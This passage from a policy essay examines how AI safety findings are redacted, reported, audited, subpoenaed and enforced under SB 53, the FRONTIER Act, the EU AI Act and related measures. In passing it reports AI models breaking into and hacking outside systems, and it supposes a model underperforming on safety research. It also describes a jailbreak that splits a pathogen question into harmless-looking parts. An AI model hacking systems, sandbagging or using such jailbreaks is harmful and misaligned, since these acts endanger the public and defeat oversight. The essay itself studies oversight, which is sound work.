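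5. **Giving secret safety methods to competitors.** This would probably be a taking unless the company had notice and received a real benefit, such as a licence. Payment would solve the property problem, at a price that nobody can predict.
6. **Publishing a disputed verdict in the government's words.** The conflict minerals and glyphosate rulings both went against this kind of duty, and paying the company would not make it lawful.

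## Redaction, confidential reporting and exchange between rival developers

A requirement to report confidentially is easier to defend in court than a requirement to publish, and it keeps sensitive details away from attackers and rivals. Laws that require publication usually protect those details by letting companies redact them from the public version. But if a law allows too much redaction, a company can comply by publishing a document with nothing useful in it.

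### What companies may remove

SB 53 lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the full text for five years. It does not have to show that text to anyone, so officials who doubted a redaction would have to make a separate legal demand to read the missing passage.

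| | SB 53 (the RAISE Act is similar) | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company may leave out of the public version | Trade secrets; details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | SB 53's grounds, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" |
| Must it give reasons? | Yes | No | Yes |
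| Who receives the full text? | Nobody automatically | The AI Office | The Under Secretary |

The FRONTIER Act restricts redactions more tightly in independent verifiers' reports than in companies' own transparency reports. A company may redact a verifier's report only "to the extent reasonably necessary". If the Under Secretary, the U.S. Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the redacted text. The bill does not specify what happens after the review, but a company that left an excessive redaction in place could apparently face daily fines. The bill provides no such review for companies' own transparency reports.

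All these rules are easy to avoid because they apply only to passages a company deletes. If a company leaves an important number out of a summary from the start, readers see no redaction to ask about. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had no specific redactions to comment on. Yet the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

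### Keeping secrets inside government

A confidential report can become public if the agency holding it has to release it under public records law. SB 53 protects companies' reports from public records requests. The FRONTIER Act does the same for verifiers' reports and their supporting material, but its section on incident reports and quarterly risk summaries has no such exemption. To withhold those documents, the government would probably have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted that exemption broadly in 2019, so most requests would probably fail.

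Hackers can still get into systems that hold confidential reports. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's system for company filings, took unpublished earnings figures and traded on them. In January 2024 hackers entered a federal system in which chemical plants were legally required to describe their security weaknesses. The agency responsible found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files, but could not rule out that they had seen them.

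Attackers also target verifiers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and that in May they tried to reach its internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Regulators and verifiers can limit the danger by reading the most hazardous material at the developer's offices instead of keeping copies.

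### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available example of what a verifier can see and how little of it may reach the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

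Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material was confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR had worked on similar terms earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Those companies could decide what non-public evidence METR released but had no editorial control.

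Three weeks before the assessment appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) made the general argument that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. According to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evaluators saw how much computing power went to each area of training, along with forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic's argument is strong here because a rival could use such figures to choose which experiments to run. If the worry is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing them could make matters worse.

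The case for openness rests on scientific uncertainty. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) argues that companies' safety claims cannot be cleanly verified because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which supports the argument. Ambiguous evidence needs more than the single auditor who can confirm a bank balance, because later readers may notice what earlier ones missed.

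Outsiders can still check some of METR's work. Its published estimate relies partly on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, so readers can see how much the answer depends on the method. But they have to trust METR about AI's share of the acceleration and about possible bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows readers where they are relying on trust.

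METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, it depends on companies for access, so it has a reason not to fight too hard over redactions.

METR's access also showed that Anthropic's public risk report that August left out most of the company's doubt about how much AI had sped up its research. The report's claim that the speedup was considerable, though less than a factor of two, was defensible. But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR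 agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A UK House of Commons committee has since asked for the missing evidence. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the unredacted report, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the risk of helping competitors was a reason not to publish the report, but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

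Byrne's logic is sound, but giving trade secrets to a parliamentary committee is risky. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained and published internal Facebook emails that a Californian court had sealed. A government body with secure premises and technical staff, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would be a safer recipient. White mentioned Anthropic's work with the institute but did not say whether the institute had seen the report.

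The FRONTIER Act would give American officials the full report by requiring a licensed verifier to send it to the Under Secretary at the same time as to the company. The public might still see no more than it did in November, since Anthropic could call most of the same material a trade secret.

### One finding in three versions

A law could divide a finding among the public, a regulator and a verifier. Take the hypothetical developer whose model gave dangerous help with a pathogen in four out of a hundred attempts. Its public report might read:

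> We made 100 attempts to get the model to help someone produce a dangerous pathogen, with the safeguards customers have. It gave dangerous help in four. Our limit, set before the test, was 1%. We changed the safeguards and made 200 new attempts, and the model gave dangerous help in one. We have withheld the prompts, the answers and the method that defeated the safeguards. An independent verifier has read them and agrees that publishing them would help attackers.

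This reveals nothing an attacker could use, but it lets readers question the developer's reassurance. One failure in 200 is an observed rate of 0.5%, well below the limit, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. The developer therefore needs more tests to show that its repair was good enough.

The regulator would receive the same text with an addition:

> All four answers came from prompts that split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. The answers could have saved a trained biologist several weeks on one step, but would have been of little use to a beginner. Our staff had used this version internally for seven weeks. We searched our records and found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness. The same method may work on other companies' models.

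Officials could use this to judge how serious the failure was, demand further tests and warn other developers. They would not need to store the prompts.

The verifier would work at the developer's offices, with access to all 300 prompts and answers, the scoring instructions, the logs of any earlier attempts and both versions of the model. It could rescore the answers and try new prompts. It would also report whether the public version was a fair account and whether each redaction was necessary. METR (2026) did something close to this in March, when it reviewed an unredacted report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its review also covered the redactions in the public version.

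The arrangement would fail if the developer could redact the figures of four and one hundred, or the 1% limit. Lawmakers could prevent that by listing the facts a company must always publish, such as the number of attempts, the main result and any limit set in advance.

Regulators could also put a time limit on secrecy, as security researchers do. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and waits a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing. The deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly. A deadline would work less well for AI, because some jailbreaks have no complete fix and a company cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download. Instructions for making a pathogen also stay dangerous no matter how long a company waits. An outside review of each redaction after, say, a year would be safer than automatic publication.

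### What rivals already share

A weakness that affects several companies' models is worth reporting to competitors as well as to officials. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement is voluntary. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very few details of how it works are public, so outsiders cannot tell how often members use it, or whether OpenAI used it to warn the other members about the Hugging Face attack. Developers outside the forum may never receive its warnings.

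The public knows far more about a trial in the summer of 2025, in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. They relaxed some of the external safeguards for the tests and published the results in August. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much too willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and bioweapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following higher-priority instructions but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on some jailbreak tests. In a test of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes.

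Neither company had to reveal how it trained its models, which makes cross-testing much easier to agree on than sharing safety methods. A competitor also brings different tests and has little reason to overlook faults. But the trial covered only models already on sale, so it could not have revealed dangers in the companies' internal models. The two companies also remained commercial rivals. That same summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

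### When antitrust law gets in the way

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices, divide customers or limit output. They judge most exchanges of information by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Two companies that tell each other about a jailbreak run little antitrust risk, because the information has almost nothing to do with prices or sales. The risk grows if they also discuss when they will release their next models or how much computing power they plan to buy. An agreement to delay a dangerous model carries the most risk, since a court could see it as a limit on output even if the companies had good reasons for it.

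Felstead's list of possible collaborations covers almost this whole range, from cross-testing and sharing information about incidents to an agreed pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter useful cooperation, even where the companies would win. Anthropic asked for official guidance on the subject in 2024. Later that year the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

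Felstead suggests clearer guidance from regulators and new legislation modelled on existing laws about information sharing and joint research. One obvious model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust liability when they exchanged information about cyber threats, but not when they fixed prices or divided markets. Another law protects research joint ventures that notify the government. Courts must weigh the ventures' benefits, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not triple that amount. The EU also has an exemption for joint research, but for competitors it generally applies only if their combined market share is 25% or less, a limit the leading AI developers might well exceed.

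An antitrust exemption would remove one reason for developers to withhold safety methods, but they could still choose to withhold them. Today a developer could use antitrust law as an excuse, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether its fear was genuine. An exemption would make that excuse much harder to believe.

If the law required each company to report to a regulator, antitrust law's ban on restrictive agreements would not apply to those reports, because the companies would not have agreed to anything with one another. The regulator could then warn every developer, including those outside the Frontier Model Forum, without naming the company that found the problem, much as NASA does with pilots' reports. Confidential reporting would also give rivals less of the information that makes them speed up in Ding's model.

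If lawmakers wanted companies to share findings directly, the safest course would be a federal law that specified the information to be shared and expressly exempted its exchange from antitrust liability. A state law would offer weaker protection, because federal courts excuse anticompetitive conduct by private companies acting under state law only if the state has a clear policy of allowing the conduct and actively supervises it.

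## How regulators find out what was withheld

The EPA found out what DuPont had withheld about PFOA only because a lawyer suing the company sent it the documents, and regulators can't count on that happening. A register of planned tests would help them spot some missing results, as it does for drug trials, but none of the AI laws in force creates one. Regulators therefore have to rely on subpoenas, orders for specified information, employees who are willing to speak, and outside verifiers with access to a company's records.

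### Outside verifiers

Illinois is the first state to make AI developers hire an outside auditor. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires any frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to have an independent third party check its compliance annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The requirement begins in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have appropriate experience and can see all the material it needs, provided it follows the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

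Several bills would go further.

| Rule | Who is covered | What outsiders would check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Revenue above $500 million | Compliance | Every year |
| FRONTIER Act audit (federal bill) | Large developers | Compliance | Every year |
| FRONTIER Act verification (federal bill) | Very large developers | Whether safeguards are good enough | Continuously |
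| Massachusetts Senate proposal | AI developers | Potential catastrophic risks | Every four months |
| California AB 1 (bill) | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier research and development | Safety, through evaluators inside the company | Continuously |

An auditor who checks compliance mainly compares what a company did with what it promised in its published framework, so a company that promised little will pass easily. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have the harder job of judging whether a developer's safeguards achieve an "acceptable" level of risk, which the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office defines as low enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, since nobody can measure the benefits or the risk well. But verifiers could read the company's unredacted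 records at any time, and one that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce.

A developer could defeat any of these checks by leaving a test out of the records it shows. Verifiers can look for gaps by comparing test logs with records of computing use, because every test uses some computing power. SB 27, a California bill introduced on 7 December, would help a little. It would require developers to publish monthly, independently verified figures on how they divide their computing power among risk mitigation, research and development, and customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Monthly totals are too coarse to reveal a missing test that took an afternoon, but they could show that a company had reduced the share of computing power it uses for risk mitigation.

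### Who chooses the auditor

In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor. Very large developers would also hire their own verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, as would developers under the Massachusetts proposal described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. An auditor that reports too many problems may lose the client.

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit on particulates when 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had someone else recheck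 some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants polluted less.

Judging an AI model is harder than checking a smokestack, and a verifier's bias would be harder to prove because there is often no correct reading to compare with its opinion, so the choice of verifier matters more. Of the American proposals, California's AB 1 comes closest to the Gujarat reform. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had questioned in August whether anyone was complying with SB 53, introduced it on 7 December. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the 1970s and recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies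 it regulates. California could charge similar fees, so that developers would pay for evaluators they had not picked.

The FRONTIER Act deals with the conflict less directly. The government would license the verifiers, so a verifier could lose its license as well as a client, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But the bill's pre-emption of state law would probably stop AB 1's evaluators from starting work, and Illinois might lose its audits too.

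### Too few people who can do the work

Illinois lawmakers argued about who was qualified to audit an AI company. State Senator John Curran complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing it, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then clarified who could conduct an audit and what it should include. Curran became a co-sponsor, but the trade association TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Anthropic was among those who recommended changes for the amendments, and although its expertise was probably useful, it was helping to write the rules for its own auditors.

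California passed two laws in September on the qualifications of AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which an analysis for the California State Assembly calls "super-auditors" because they could assess whether a model does better than the legal minimum. AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing audits needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared that California's standards would conflict with national and international ones still in development. The register may not be ready until a year after Illinois's audit duty begins.

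METR's October assessment of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many people the work would need. It took 27.5 person-weeks and concentrated on one question. Repeating it every four months at six developers would take 495 person-weeks a year, or about ten full-time people. Covering five dangers in the same depth would take about fifty. Hiring that many is possible, but few people have the skills, and the developers want to hire them too. The pool is small enough that people move between oversight work and the developers. One of the writers of *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53, now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, while one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI.

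### The White House accord

The largest developers have already promised outside audits. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent directors oversees the whole process and makes sure that problems are fixed.

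The outside auditors would report to the directors' committee, so a company could keep an unfavorable audit private. Illinois, by contrast, has rules on publishing audit results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said it was only "a start". Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop their models. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, the audits could reduce risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race.

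The promise could still have some legal effect, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. It would have an easy case against a developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned.

### What a US agency can demand

An agency that suspects something specific can demand a company's records directly. The *Morton Salt* test makes such a demand hard to resist, even when the agency has no evidence of wrongdoing. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court added that a company objecting to the burden must show that the demand threatens to seriously disrupt its normal business, which few large companies can do. However, the FTC cannot punish a refusal itself and must ask a court to order compliance. A determined company can delay compliance for months by fighting the request in court.

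The FTC usually investigates consumer protection cases with a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. In mid-October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry began that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

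The inquiry relies on the FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it could obtain research findings that no AI law requires a company to report. As in a securities fraud case, a hidden test result would be most useful if it contradicted something the company had said, here to its customers. The public may not see the result, because the agency generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case.

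The company pays for the search and its lawyers, while taxpayers pay the investigators. That limits how many demands an agency can pursue. Agencies can also misuse these demands. In 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a group that criticises conservative media, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's journalism.

### What the European Commission can demand

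Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. The Commission can fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Under Article 92, officials can test the model themselves, either to check whether the company is complying when the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. They can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the work. Neither article lets officials search a company's offices without notice, a power they have in competition cases.

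By mid-October, after the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. The companies may argue that the act's research exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers would reveal little about what happened, because its requests must concern duties that apply.

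### What a demand cannot reach

A subpoena can produce only records that already exist. Suppose OpenAI's staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra doing poor work on safety research but had never measured the problem. A subpoena might have turned up their complaints in old messages, but not how much worse the model did on safety research than on other work, because nobody would have run the tests. European officials with access to the model could have run those tests under Article 92, if they had thought to. Article 92 is therefore a more powerful tool than a subpoena for finding dangers that a company has chosen not to study.

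Companies can also make sure that few records exist. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had let employees' chats auto-delete when it should have preserved them for a lawsuit. AI laws could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep test logs for several years, whether or not anyone is investigating.

Some executives hide the evidence. The FTC was already investigating Uber's data security when hackers took records on 57 million people in 2016. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. The FTC learned of the breach a year later, when Uber's new management disclosed it. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC's investigation.

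### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal things that no document records, such as a decision not to run a test or a warning that a manager gave only in conversation. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees take most of the risk in speaking out, since it can end their careers, and a company can make exposure less likely by limiting who sees a bad result. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

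SB 53 forbids frontier developers to stop certain employees from making protected reports or to retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The report can go to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate the problem. If a fired employee shows that such a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

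The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out thousands of other staff, along with freelancers, temporary workers and board members, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The article argues that many well-known critics of AI companies would have had no protection, either because of their job titles or because they spotted a problem too early. This criticism is fair for reports of danger but less persuasive for reports of lawbreaking, because an older California law protects almost any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government, and a misleading safety report violates SB 53.

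Illinois's law has its own confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and its whistleblower protections start in January 2027. California's AB 1 would strengthen that state's rules. The FRONTIER Act has no such protections, although the draft that preceded it, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* from Rep. Trahan's office, included them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if the company had broken no law, and workers who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay.

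None of these measures rewards people for coming forward. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Staff at an AI company can already qualify for these awards, but only if concealing the danger also misled investors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of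 the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may reasonably limit what its staff tell outsiders, including evaluators it has invited in, and an employee may reasonably think those evaluators need to know more than the company has approved. What the researchers shared is not public, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

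SB 53 might not have protected OpenAI employees even if they had warned METR of a serious danger. METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, so reports to it are not on the law's list of protected reports. This gap is serious because verifiers depend on what staff tell them, and interviews are much less useful if staff worry about their jobs. Lawmakers could close the gap by protecting anything an employee tells an official verifier about safety, while still letting companies punish people who pass the same information to competitors or the public.

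### What the fines amount to

Even when a regulator finds that something was withheld, the fines are small relative to the largest companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day.

| Maximum fine | Time Anthropic would need to earn it |
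|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations: $3 million | 23 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act: $1 million per violation per day | 8 minutes of each day's revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, disobeying an emergency order: $10 million per violation per day | 78 minutes of each day's revenue |
| EU AI Act: 3% of annual worldwide turnover | 11 days |

The European figure makes the law look stronger than it is, because the AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year and Anthropic has grown very fast. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it had earned at that rate all year, the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million, which is less than one day's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. American fines could add up over many violations, but a company that delayed a damaging report for a month under the FRONTIER Act would risk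 about $30 million for that violation, and the delay might be worth far more than that before a large share sale.

An order that stops a company from using or selling a model would do the company much more harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could provisionally suspend a model for up to 45 days. A 45-day suspension of a model that brought in half of Anthropic's revenue would cost the company about $4 billion. But the Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, so could not suspend a model merely to punish a company for a missing report. California's AB 1 is better suited to missing reports because the state could issue an emergency order requiring a company to disclose information about an incident. In the EU, the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

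Regulators could also impose long-term supervision. FTC settlements often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments, so a company caught hiding one finding might have to open its records for that long. Governments could refuse to buy from developers that withhold safety findings, a threat that would matter most to companies with large public contracts.

Personal liability may be the easiest sanction to add. An AI law could require a named executive to certify every year that the company's list of safety tests is complete, including abandoned tests, much as securities law requires executives to certify financial reports. An executive who risked prison for a false certification would have good reason to ask the safety team what was missing from the list.
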